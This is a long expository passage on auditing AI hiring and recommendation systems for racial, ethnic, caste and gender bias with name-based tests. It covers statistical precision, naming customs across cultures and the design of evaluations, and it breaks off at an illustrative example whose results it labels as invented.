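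Three hundred members of the category are selected at 60 percent of the comparison group's rate, well below the regulators' 80 percent threshold. An auditor who looks only at the whole category would miss this, because the category overall does slightly better than the comparison group. The remedy is *disaggregation*, splitting a broad category into smaller groups and reporting results for each.

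*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories* cites research on Scottish health records during the COVID-19 pandemic. Poor data on ethnicity hid a 68 percent higher risk from the disease among White Gypsies and Travellers. Because the problem was the quality of the records, a longer list of categories would have helped only if staff had filled it in correctly.

People of mixed background don't fit a single racial category, so some researchers leave them out or put them all in one residual group. Others use *race bridging*, which assigns each person to a single race. This makes the dataset easier to analyse, but the method's statistical models come from surveys that required multiracial people to name one main race.

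### What splitting costs

Smaller groups give less certain results. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to the next. For a selection rate *p* among *n* people, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the rate is 50 percent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 people and 2.9 points for 300. The last column of the table shows roughly how far a group's rate must be from that of a comparison group of 1,000 for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

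| People in the group | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 10.3 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 18.2 points |

In the hiring example, the smaller group is 20 points behind the comparison group, so the auditor would easily detect the gap even with 300 people. A 5-point gap would be statistically significant for a category of 1,000 people but not for a group of 300. If an auditor splits a category and reports "no significant difference" for each part, the report can omit a real gap.

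Splitting categories into smaller groups also increases the number of comparisons. Twelve groups make 66 pairs, and at the 5 percent level about three of those would look significant by chance even if the system treated everyone equally. A stricter threshold prevents most of these false alarms but makes real gaps harder to find. Small groups can also make individuals identifiable, especially if an audit reports results for each job separately.

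These problems are greatest in audits of real applicants, whose numbers the auditor can't increase. In a name-swap test, the tester can create as many Vietnamese or Lebanese applicants as the budget allows, but the reader may not connect the names with the smaller group. Without evidence that the reader does, splitting a list of Asian names into five shorter lists may not give the tester five different signals.

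### The case for broad categories

Broad categories are often the right ones for studying discrimination. A landlord who refuses Asian tenants may not know or care whether an applicant is Korean or Vietnamese. If so, the landlord's crude category predicts the refusals better than a more accurate one. There is some evidence that broad groups also capture much of the inequality in people's lives. In Howell and Emerson's comparison, a measure with five self-identified racial groups explained more of the variation in income, housing and health in the United States than the alternatives.

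A language model may group people more finely or more coarsely than standard categories do. Its training data includes a great deal about both Korea and Vietnam, and it may well associate different things with each. A tester can check this by comparing results for Korean and Vietnamese names before deciding to combine them.

The second reason to keep the standard list is legal. An audit that uses the regulator's categories can show whether a company has met its obligations, but the results may have no legal force if the auditor makes up other categories. Civil rights groups also depend on the official figures. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Census Bureau that reliable census data are critical to its voting-rights cases. But US law also prohibits discrimination by national origin, so a Lebanese applicant can have a legal claim even though the reporting forms have no Lebanese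 category.

Stable categories also make it possible to tell whether conditions are improving. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9 to 10.2 percent of the population. Contreras reports that a substantial part of the increase came from changes in how the Census Bureau designed the question and processed the answers. An analyst who attributed the whole increase to a change in the population would greatly overstate that change.

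An organisation can accept all of these arguments and still collect more detail than the broad categories provide. Directive No. 15 sets a minimum, and even before the 2024 revision it encouraged agencies to report smaller groups where useful, according to OMB's *Reviewing and Revising Standards on Race and Ethnicity* (2022). An organisation can always combine detailed answers into the standard groups for a regulator or a comparison with earlier years, but it can't recover the detail later if it records only "Asian".

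### Groups drawn from segregation

Benthall and Haynes propose replacing the official categories with groups that a program finds in patterns of segregation. Researchers already measure segregation, but the usual methods need racial labels to begin with. One common measure, the dissimilarity index, is

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ / W − bᵢ / B|

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood *i*, W and B are the totals for the city, and Σ means adding up the results for every neighbourhood. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods. One is home to 80 percent of its White residents and 20 percent of its Black residents, and the other has the rest. Then D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6, on a scale from 0 for no segregation to 1 for complete segregation.

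Their proposal works without the labels:

1. Collect data on each person's appearance (perhaps from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up these features for each neighbourhood.
3. Find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
4. Score each person on that combination, and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
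5. Use these groups in place of race when testing or correcting a system.

A second version replaces neighbourhoods with social networks and looks for the features that divide circles of friends.

The method's groups would reflect the divisions in a particular city instead of a national list, and would change as the city changed. The method might also reveal a disadvantaged group that official forms don't list. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested it, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds might not correspond to race.

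Suppose the neighbourhoods of a city differ mainly in their shares of poor and foreign-born residents, and the two tend to go together. The program would put poor immigrants at one end of its scale and rich people born in the country at the other. Black residents born in the country would be spread between the middle and the rich end, depending on their income. A test based on these groups could miss discrimination against Black people altogether. Checking for this failure would require the racial labels that the method is meant to avoid.

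Hanna and colleagues also object that race affects people's lives whether or not a program uses the word, so replacing it with a similar category avoids the problem instead of measuring it. They add that groups that make sense for housing may make little sense for policing or employment, and that people would probably treat the new groups as races anyway. Many customers of genetic testing companies already treat their ancestry results this way, despite scientists' warnings.

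The method also intrudes on privacy far more than one voluntary question about race does, because it needs photographs and details of class and origin for everyone. People could not easily complain of discrimination against a group that has no name and may change with the next batch of data.

An auditor could still use the method to search for groups that the standard categories miss, then examine who belongs to them and whether the system treats them worse. This would suit a company with detailed records of real applicants, but it would not help with a name-swap test, because invented applicants have no neighbours or friends from whom a program could infer their group.

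## Naming customs that US name lists do not fit

Most name-based tools take gender from a person's first name and race or national origin mainly from the surname. They rely on everyone having a first name followed by a surname and keeping both for life. Much of the world's population, including many people in the United States, doesn't fit this pattern.

### What the last word of a name can mean

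An Icelander's last name usually consists of a parent's first name and the word for son or daughter. Gunnar's daughter is Gunnarsdóttir and his son is Gunnarsson. A surname table would treat the siblings' names as unrelated, and a gender tool that reads only first names would miss the clearest sign of gender. Swedes often formed names this way until the nineteenth century, according to Gautam and colleagues. Samuelsson is now a family name that Swedish women have too, so the -son ending indicates sex in Iceland but not in Sweden.

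Many Indonesians have only one name, as did the country's first two presidents, Sukarno and Suharto. US visas give their first name as "FNU", for "first name unknown". A gender tool cannot infer gender from "FNU", and BISG would search a table of surnames for what may be a personal name.

In India, the last word of a name may be a caste, a father's name or a single letter. Pillai, Chandiramani and Chattopadhyay, in *Personal Names as Cultural Texts*, cite the example of a Telugu man called Kandi Vijay Reddy, whose family name comes first, then his personal name, then his caste. A tool built for the Western order would guess his gender from his family name. If he shortens his name to Vijay Reddy to fit Western forms, he drops his family name and keeps his caste.

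Other Indians have removed caste from their names. Swetha S, one of 105 people Pillai and colleagues surveyed, had a great-grandfather called Nataraja Mudhaliyar, whose second name is a caste. She explained that a reformer in Tamil Nadu began a campaign against such names in 1927, and that many people there now use a parent's name or initials instead. Her S stands for her father's name, which her sister writes out in full, so a database would list the sisters under different surnames.

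Indian names can also indicate religion. Two other respondents, Aaron George and Hans M Abraham, have Biblical names that suggest a Christian family to an Indian reader, but a US tool would probably classify both men as White Americans. The survey was in English and spread through the researchers' own contacts, so it shows how varied Indian names are but not how common each custom is.

Some Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in Latin letters, as with the two names that both become Zhang Wei. Many Chinese people also use a Western name at work, and some choose ordinary English words, such as Billboard or Pray. *Name of Thrones*, a 2025 study of how models rank students by name, found that models assigned higher status to East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls, when they had Western first names. A tester who gives every Asian applicant an English first name may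 therefore get a different result from one who uses Asian first names.

### Names that change with the country or the person

Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, where parents could not give them to boys until a court judgment allowed it. Some gender tools let the user specify a country, but this can make errors worse. If the user enters Germany for an Italian man named Andrea who lives in Berlin, the tool will give a higher probability that he is a woman. Class associations also vary between countries. For example, Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class.

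Research reviewed in *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022) found that migrant families are more likely to give daughters than sons a first name common in their new country. A tool that looks for foreign first names will therefore miss more of the daughters. If a woman takes her husband's surname, an audit that infers origin from surnames may record a change in her ethnicity when she marries. In one survey cited by Gautam and colleagues, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one, for which a gender tool can return only a guess or no result.

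Governments have also imposed names. Canada's residential schools gave Indigenous children English or French names, and many survivors later chose such names for their own children and grandchildren. *The power of names* (Anderson, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2022) describes Ta7talíya Nahanee, whose grandfather gave her the English name on her official documents. In 2021 Canada began to let Indigenous people reclaim their names on passports free of charge, but it refused her application because legal names can't contain numerals. In her language, Sḵwx̱wú7mesh, the 7 is a letter that stands for a catch in the throat. An auditor who inferred her background from official records would see only the English name. Even if the government had accepted the 7, many text-cleaning programs would delete it.

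### Counting names and counting people

A tool can recognise most people's names and still miss nearly all the different names in a population. Weitman studied 100 years of first names in Israel's population registry. Names with more than 100 bearers covered 91 percent of the people but made up 2.93 percent of the different names. The other 97 percent of names belonged to the remaining 9 percent of people, so the average common name had about 335 times as many bearers as the average rare one.

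Suppose a gender tool is right about every common name in this registry and half of the rare ones. It would then be right about 95.5 percent of people but only 51.5 percent of names. The developer could truthfully advertise 95.5 percent accuracy. A tester who picked at random from the list of distinct names would mostly be testing names that hardly anyone has, and would measure about 51.5 percent.

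The share of people is usually the more relevant figure, but like any overall accuracy rate, it can hide a high error rate in one community. The Chuukese people of Micronesia are an extreme case: they traditionally give every child a unique name, so frequency tables cannot help with their names.

### What Belgians read in a foreign name

European researchers often compare how employers treat applicants of different national origins, such as Moroccans and Turks. This requires employers to tell the names apart. Martiniello and Verhaeghe tested this in April 2021 by asking 990 people of Belgian origin in Flanders to judge ten names each from a set of 180. The table covers names in which both parts came from the same country.

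| Origin of the name | Correctly read as Belgian or foreign | Correct country | Correct gender | Seen as religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 79.5% | – | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Polish | 98.5% | 35.0% | 90.4% | 31.1% |
| Moroccan | 98.9% | 34.0% | 80.1% | 45.8% |
| Turkish | 98.7% | 34.5% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Congolese | 98.6% | 11.4% | 70.9% | 35.2% |

Respondents could nearly always tell that a name was foreign but seldom knew where it came from. If Belgian employers perceive names similarly, a study that finds more discrimination against Moroccan names than Polish ones can't attribute the difference to nationality alone. The difference may also reflect religion or class, since respondents placed Moroccan names in a lower class more often than Polish ones, but about 40 percent said they didn't know a person's religiosity or class from the name.

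Low gender recognition is a problem for anyone studying Turkish women. Only 13.2 percent of respondents recognised the gender of Sevgi Gül, compared with 100 percent for Yusuf Yüksel. Combining a Belgian first name with a foreign surname makes gender clearer, and respondents identified it about 92 percent of the time. But this also changes other signals, because respondents were less likely to see the person as religious or poorly educated.

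### How well software places a name

A program may recognize more names than a Flemish survey respondent does, but it also recognizes some names better than others. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested the name tool on 88,699 authors of medical papers in 22 countries with few immigrants, assuming that each author came from the country where they worked. The table shows the results for some of these countries.

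| Country | Correct country of origin |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 94.0% |
| Pakistan | 93.8% |
| Poland | 91.2% |
| China | 75.8% |
| India | 63.5% |
| Tanzania | 43.5% |
| Nepal | 30.6% |
| Iraq | 26.8% |
| Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Philippines | 0% |

NamSor labelled most Brazilian names Portuguese and most Mexican and Cuban names Spanish, which are reasonable guesses about language but misidentify the people. It got even the continent right for only 12.7 percent of Filipino names, and classified Erika Marie Bascos, a researcher in the Philippines, as French. Some of the recorded errors were due to the test itself, which, for example, marked NamSor wrong for classifying Muhammad Bilal, who worked at a Chinese university, as being of Pakistani origin.

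NamSor was right about 72.7 percent of all authors, but a fifth of them were Polish, and the average is about 59 percent if each country counts equally. Discarding its less confident guesses helps much more for some countries than others. With a cut-off of 70 percent, accuracy among the remaining authors rose from 75.8 to 93.7 percent for Nigeria but only from 30.6 to 32.1 percent for Nepal, and it stayed at zero for the Philippines.

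Chatbots make such guesses without being asked. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models adapt their answers when a prompt includes the user's name, and found that they made strong assumptions about users' backgrounds across many cultures. For example, if a woman in Ohio called Andrea Rossi asks what to cook for a family party, a model might suggest Italian dishes even if her family hasn't cooked them for three generations. Pawar and colleagues warn that models can assign people the wrong culture in this way and ignore differences within a culture. A test that compares only Black and White American names would not reveal these problems.

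### Testing for caste with surnames

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether models that screen résumés treat Indian applicants differently by caste. They prepared résumés for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, one résumé met all the requirements, and others lacked required qualifications or had extra ones. They made 80 named versions of each résumé, half with men's first names and half with women's. Some surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in India's 2011 caste census, and the rest served as controls. Four models with downloadable weights scored the applicants from 0 to 100.

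The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could still differ widely. On a software résumé with two qualifications missing, one model gave Pooja Nadar, whose surname was in the Scheduled group, 55 points and Pooja Duraisamy 78. Another model gave Rahul Damor, whose surname was also in that group, 30 points for a surgeon's job and Rahul Tiwari 70. A third case went the other way, with Sneha Yadav scoring 78 and Sneha Jha 55.

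These cases are weak evidence of caste bias because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. If a model's scores for one résumé vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of 80 scores will be about 24 points apart on average. The researchers also had many combinations of résumé and model to search. An erratic score still harms an applicant who loses a job because of it, even if caste bias didn't cause the score.

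The surnames also indicate caste less clearly than the two groups imply. Duraisamy is a Tamil man's personal name, so as a surname it is often just the father's name and doesn't indicate caste. Yadav, which Roy and colleagues call a "reserved" surname, usually belongs to a caste that the government lists among the Other Backward Classes, a separate category from the Scheduled Castes. If names in both groups are ambiguous, a real difference between castes will look smaller than it is.

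In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations. Only 8 to 11 percent of the surnames were from the Scheduled group, although Scheduled Castes and Tribes made up 29 percent of the population in the 2011 census. The researchers interpret this as underrepresentation, and it may be. But the 29 percent includes people who have adopted neutral surnames to avoid discrimination, so even a model that matched the distribution of surnames in India perfectly might produce fewer than 29 percent from the Scheduled group.

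Earlier evidence on caste is mixed. Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. *Invisible Filters* (2025) put names that signalled caste, region and gender on Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste or region in four models. The study had only 400 data points, so it could have missed a small effect.

Tests that don't rely on names alone have found larger differences. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) told nine models who the user was, using 87 descriptions covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural home. The models advised on salaries, pay rises and freelance prices, and the figures they gave differed by 20.2 percent on average between otherwise identical prompts. This average covers all six attributes, not just caste, and counts every gap as positive whichever group benefits,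 so random variation adds to it.

Matchmaking gives clearer evidence that models have learned the caste hierarchy. *Sima AIunty* (2026) found that models rated marriages within a caste highest and gave lower ratings as the distance between castes grew. They applied a further penalty to Dalits, who are at the bottom of the hierarchy. So if a hiring test based on surnames finds no caste bias, it is unlikely to be because the models haven't learned about caste. The models may leave caste out of hiring decisions, or they may not connect these surnames with caste. A tester can check which is true by asking the models which caste each surname suggests.

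### Twenty-five groups in twelve countries

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered more of the world than most name tests do. They studied hiring committees of several AI agents, which assess a candidate separately and then debate. They took real CVs from a recruitment dataset and gave them names from 25 groups in 12 countries, and matching universities and cities. Three models produced more than 311,000 decision records.

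Final hiring rates were fairly even, so a test that measured only those rates would have missed a difference in how often the agents flagged candidates for extra checks. Committees of agents running on GPT-5.4-mini flagged 30.5 percent of White British candidates and 35.7 percent of Black British candidates. When a single agent made the decision, the two rates were nearly identical.

To summarise results across countries, the researchers labelled one group in each country the majority and another the minority. The table shows some of these labels.

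| Country | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White | Black |
| South Africa | Black | White |
| India | North Indian | South Indian |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | Hausa |
| China | Han | Han |
| Germany, Brazil, Argentina | One group only | – |

The labels repeat much of the problem that the wider list of names was meant to solve. In the United States the minority is the historically disadvantaged group, but in South Africa it is White people, who held power under apartheid. If a model favoured White candidates in both countries, the two effects would partly cancel out in a combined figure. No ethnic group is a majority in Nigeria, and most estimates put the Hausa ahead of the Yoruba. The Indian labels leave out caste and religion. The study has nothing to compare in four of the twelve countries, so it can't detect bias against Turkish Germans or Uyghurs.

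Zhao and colleagues prefer comparisons within one country, which avoids most of the trouble with combined figures. Their British result, for example, doesn't depend on what "minority" means in South Africa. But adding countries to a list helps little if the groups within each country don't match the divisions that matter there.

### Whether a US test needs only US names

American names are enough for a test whose conclusions are limited to the United States. An employer in Ohio who wants to know whether its screening tool disadvantages Black applicants should use names that Americans associate with Black and White people, and adding Icelandic names would waste money. But developers sell the same models all over the world. India was ChatGPT's largest market in December 2025, with 73 million daily users, according to Nair and colleagues. A developer that tests its model only with American names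 learns nothing about whether the model treats those users differently by caste.

People with names like Vijay Reddy, Zhang Wei and Andrea Rossi also apply for jobs in the United States, and an audit that leaves out such names can't show how the tool treats them. There is good reason to check. In a Toronto experiment described by Anderson and colleagues, Oreopoulos (2011) sent employers thousands of invented résumés. A résumé from Matthew Wilson was much more likely to get a callback than the same one from Asif Sheikh, Yong Zhang or Rahul Kaur, even when the résumé listed a Canadian degree and fluent English and French.

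The last of those names, Rahul Kaur, shows how easily a tester can make a mistake when adding unfamiliar names. Rahul is a man's name, while Kaur is traditionally a name for Sikh women. Many employers in Toronto probably noticed only that the name sounded Indian, but one who knew Punjabi customs might have wondered whether it was an error.

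## Designing an evaluation that answers the criticisms

A few Punjabi speakers could have pointed out the problem with the name Rahul Kaur before any employer saw it. Testers can also address many other criticisms of name-based methods if they consider them before collecting data. Doing so costs money or narrows the conclusions, and some critics would still object.

### Deciding what to measure

"Is this hiring system biased?" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

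| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the system respond to names? | Its scores for the same applications under many names |
| Does it treat a perceived group differently? | The same scores, plus a check of what it infers from the names |
| Do people who identify with a group get worse outcomes? | Real applicants' results and, ideally, their own account of their group |

The last question probably matters most to applicants, and no number of invented résumés can answer it.

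Gautam and colleagues offer a list of questions for anyone who plans to use names in this way. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
| Names and people | Is the study about names, or about people identified by their names? Which features of either one matter? |
| Context | Where and when do the names, people and categories come from? Does the study need software that processes names? |
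| Harms and power | Whom could the study harm, and how can researchers reduce the harm? Does it describe how people see names or prescribe how they should? Who gains or loses power? |
| Refusal | Is the study still worth doing? |

Evaluators can save a lot of work by asking whether the study needs names at all. An employer that can delete names before the system reads an application may not need to measure how the system responds to them. Other details in the résumé can still suggest race or gender, so the employer would have to test how the system responds to those instead.

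A tester who finds that a model identifies Jamal as a Black man is describing an association. If a developer then trains the model to do this every time, the developer is prescribing who can be called Jamal.

Gautam and colleagues don't say when a study stops being worthwhile. A company could start by writing down what it would change if the test found a gap.

### Pretesting the names

Nobody has found a name that signals race to everyone. In the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, the most recognisable full names were Thomas Wagner (identified as White by 93.1 percent of respondents), Wei Li (Asian, 91 percent), Lakisha Jackson (Black, 89.1 percent), and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez (Hispanic, both 87.5 percent).

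Misread names usually make a gap look smaller. If a system treats applicants only according to the race it infers, and takes everyone to be either Black or White, then

measured gap = (share of Black names read as Black − share of White names read as Black) × true gap

If a system reads 80 percent of the Black names and 5 percent of the White names as Black, a true gap of 4 points will show up as 3. Two systems with the same bias can get different results because one recognises the names more often.

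Before the test, a tester should have people rate the race, class and national origin that each full name suggests. The raters should resemble the people who make the decision, such as recruiters. Crabtree and colleagues also recommend looking at how much respondents disagree about a name, as well as the average rating.

The tester then has to decide whether to match the name lists on social class. Matched lists come closer to isolating race, but they require less distinctive names, because the most recognisable ones rarely match on class. Unmatched lists may be closer to real applicants' names. A tester with enough resources should run both and report the results separately, since critics disagree about whether class is part of race.

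The system under test needs to rate the names too, and its ratings are easier to compare with people's if both get the same questions. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same rating task about Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that emerged in multicultural cities. The two gave similar answers.

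If the system's ratings of the names differ sharply from people's, the tester should rephrase the question to check whether the wording caused the difference. Asking about each name alone and inside an application also helps, because a model may recognise a name in a list but not in a long text.

Some testers skip human ratings of names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a test of how models judge startup founders, used ChatGPT-generated names to reflect a language model's associations. This approach is cheap and suits a study of models. But another model may have different associations, and without human ratings the tester can't compare the result with discrimination by people.

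Human ratings are fairly cheap. Oldenhof and colleagues paid participants £1.80 for a session of about 12 minutes. If each person can rate 20 names in that time, collecting 30 ratings for each of 200 names would take 300 people and cost £540 before fees. Recruiters would charge more.

### Why many names beat many repeats

Each run of *Auditing a Moving Target* sent a model 5,400 requests, or 900 for each of six origin groups. But each group had only three men's names and three women's names, which the researchers acknowledge is few. If a model happens to respond less favorably to one of those names, sending more requests with the same name won't correct for that.

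The effect on precision is easy to calculate. Suppose each group has *k* names and the tester sends *m* requests for each name. Names within a group differ from one another with a standard deviation of σₙ, and answers for the same name vary with a standard deviation of σᵣ. The average for one name then has a variance of σₙ² + σᵣ²/m. Averaging over *k* names divides this by *k*, and comparing two groups doubles it, so

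standard error of the gap = √(2 × (σₙ²/k + σᵣ²/(km)))

Suppose σₙ is 0.1 and σᵣ is 0.5 on a five-point scale, and the tester can afford 1,000 requests per group.

| Names per group | Requests per name | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.02 |

For the same number of requests, testing fifty names gives a result more than three times as precise as testing two. With two names, the standard error would still be 0.10 after a million requests, because more requests for the same two names don't measure how the model treats any other name.

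An analysis that treats every request as independent will greatly underestimate the error. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which analysed about 2 billion data points, avoids this by averaging the scores for each name or other entity before running any statistical test, so the sample size is the number of entities.

Applications need variety for the same reason. One part of Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment used only six medical cases. They tested how often all six differences would fall in the same direction by chance. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 2/64, or 0.031. With seven comparisons, the strictest threshold was about 0.007, so no result could have been significant.

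Extra names don't always add much precision. Vohra and Ravikiran found that names within a group differed by only 0.004 standard deviations. If σₙ is that small and σᵣ is 1, going from two names to fifty reduces the standard error only from 0.0449 to 0.0447. But a tester can't know that σₙ is small without trying a reasonable number of names.

A longer list also can't remove the effect of an attribute that all the names in one group share. If fifty Black names all sound poorer than fifty White ones, the tester gets a precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class. But a longer list does let the tester compare names within each group. If the model also scores poorer-sounding names lower among the White names, class probably explains part of the gap.

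### Choosing cues and settings

Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues often lead to different verdicts. They recommend using several cues that people really give, and reporting the result for each cue and the range across them. A pooled figure can mislead, since a penalty of 4 points under one cue and an advantage of 4 points under another would average to zero.

They also recommend auditing each cue before drawing conclusions from it. The tester should check how strongly the cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the text's length, wording or emotional tone, and what other social attributes it suggests. For example, a line about volunteering for a Black engineers' association also suggests an interest in engineering and a willingness to volunteer. The White applicant needs a line about volunteering for another engineers' association, or the test will also measure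 the value of volunteering.

Tonneau and colleagues recognise that the two recommendations conflict to some extent. A bare label such as "Black male" changes little besides race and gender but rarely appears in a real application. Realistic cues carry more attributes that the tester has to check. Using more cues also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester uses five cues and calls a system biased whenever any one of them shows a significant gap at the 5 percent level, an unbiased system will fail about 23 percent of the time, assuming the five results are independent. It is best to choose the main cue in advance, based on what the system usually receives.

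The tester also has to run the system as its users do. Young and Matthews ran one Google model, Gemma 3 12B, as a compressed copy on their own computer and at higher precision through an online service. The online version recommended the high opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often, although the gaps between patient groups did not differ significantly between the two versions. Young and Matthews recommend auditing every configuration in use separately, which seems sensible.

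In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave models a fixed set of New York apartment listings and tested what they recommended to renters. Lo explains that a commercial product would first search its own database, so a tester couldn't tell whether the search or the model had left out a cheap apartment. Testing the model alone makes the cause clearer but doesn't show what the product does. An employer whose software searches for candidates before ranking them needs to test both steps.

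### Planting a gap and reporting every name

A test that finds no gap is only informative if it could have found one. To check this, a tester can plant a disparity, for example by subtracting a known amount from one group's scores, and see whether the analysis recovers it. Morla and colleagues recovered a large planted disparity, but large disparities are the easiest to find. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their rankings of patients.

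| Planted gap, in places | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found gaps of 0.25 or more. For smaller gaps, the interval included zero, so a reader would not have known that a gap existed.

Subtracting points from one group's scores after the model has answered is easy, but it checks only the analysis and can't reveal that the model failed to process the names. A more demanding check is to weaken every application in one group, perhaps by removing two years of experience, and see whether the scores fall. If they don't, the scores depend too little on the content of the applications for the test to be very informative.

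The tester should publish the average for each name, because one unusual name can make a whole group look different. In Young and Matthews' study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Of the two names used for White men, Greg Baker averaged 7.67 out of 10, while Todd Walsh and all the other names in the study averaged between 7.73 and 7.83, so nearly all of the gap came from one name. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker for White men, they might have reported a bias against White men. The gap was about a tenth of a point and they did not formally test it, so this explanation is tentative.

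A simple way to check whether the results depend on any single name is to leave out each name in turn and repeat the analysis. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this for all 40 of their names, none of the main results changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

Lo goes further and does not interpret a gap between groups if the variation between names within a group is about as large. This rule works well for short lists of names but is too strict for long ones. In the example with fifty names, a gap of 0.1 would be more than three times its standard error, but Lo would not interpret it because individual names also vary by 0.1.

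### Finding out about real people

None of this shows what happens to real applicants. To measure that, the tester needs to know their race, ethnicity or gender, and there are several ways to find out.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on the application form | People's own answers | The employer may see them | People who fear that the employer will use them |
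| Separate voluntary survey | People's own answers | Better, if a code replaces the name | Often most people |
| Trusted third party | People's own answers | The employer sees only totals | People who still decline |
| Estimate from names and addresses | Worse for some groups than others | Nobody has agreed to it | Few people, but some whole groups |

Low response rates are a serious problem for surveys, as both LinkedIn and Lockhart and colleagues found. Even a survey with a higher response rate can mislead. Suppose 40 percent of Black applicants answer, and the employer interviewed 50 percent of those who answered but only 30 percent of those who didn't. Its true interview rate for Black applicants is 38 percent. If it interviewed 50 percent of White applicants whether they answered or not, the survey will show no gap when the true gap is 12 points.

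This could easily happen if the employer sends the survey after making its decisions, since rejected applicants have less reason to help, so the employer should ask when people apply. It can also compare interview rates for everyone who answered and everyone who didn't, which requires no data on race. A large difference suggests that the respondents aren't typical of all applicants.

A fully anonymous survey can't measure bias in decisions, because nobody can link the answers to the outcomes. A third party can solve this:

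1. The employer gives each applicant a random code.
2. The applicant enters the code and answers the questions on the third party's website.
3. The employer sends the third party a list of codes and decisions.
4. The third party returns the interview rate for each group and deletes the answers.

The employer never sees anyone's answer, though it may still be able to work some out. If it receives new totals every week and only one person applied in the past week, it can find that person's answer by subtracting the old totals from the new ones. The third party should therefore report rarely and withhold figures for very small groups. This arrangement costs more than adding a question to a form, and applicants have to trust another organisation.

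Testers can estimate race, ethnicity and gender from names and addresses for nearly everyone, but errors in the estimates can hide or exaggerate a gap between groups. An employer that can ask applicants for this information has little justification for estimating it instead. Where asking everyone is impractical, testers can ask a random sample and check the estimates against the answers.

### Non-binary people and small groups

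Since a name alone can't signal that an applicant is non-binary, every version of the application should have the same name and a pronoun line reading "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". If only the non-binary applicant has this line, the system may be reacting to the line itself, which some readers associate with youth or particular politics. The test still can't show what happens to non-binary applicants who don't mention their gender.

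On a form for real people, a text box next to the listed options lets applicants describe themselves. The resulting groups will usually be small. If an employer interviews 4 of 12 non-binary applicants, the rate is 33 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 61 percent. The employer should report that the sample is too small to draw a conclusion, not that it treated applicants equally. Combining several years of data would give a larger sample but could mix results from different versions of the system.

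Gautam and colleagues recommend considering interviews for questions about identity, because they provide more detail and let people describe their own experience. Twelve interviews are too few to produce a reliable rate, but they might reveal problems that statistics can't, such as a form that rejects one applicant's name or software that addresses another as "Mr".

### A hiring assistant in two countries

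Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and employers use it in the United States and the Netherlands. To test whether names affect the scores, the company decides to compare Black and White names in the United States, and Moroccan and Dutch names in the Netherlands.

Recruiters in each country and the assistant both rate 50 full names per group. Many of the Dutch recruiters can tell only that the Moroccan names are foreign, as in the Flemish survey, but the assistant identifies nearly all of them as Moroccan. The company keeps the names because the assistant is the one making the decision.

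Each name goes on the same 20 applications, in the local language and with the employer's usual instructions, which gives 1,000 scores per group. If the standard deviation is 1 point between names and 5 points between scores for the same name, the standard error of the gap between groups is 0.3 points. The company also tests a second cue, a sentence in the cover letter about the applicant's background, with 50 wordings for each group. To check what the test can detect, the company deliberately introduces a 1-point penalty. The test detects it, but can't reliably detect a penalty of half a point.

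The results, which are invented, look like this, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Names | Cover letter |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, United States | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.4) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Moroccan minus Dutch, Netherlands | −1.5 (−2.1 to −0.9) | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

The company could then publish this claim:

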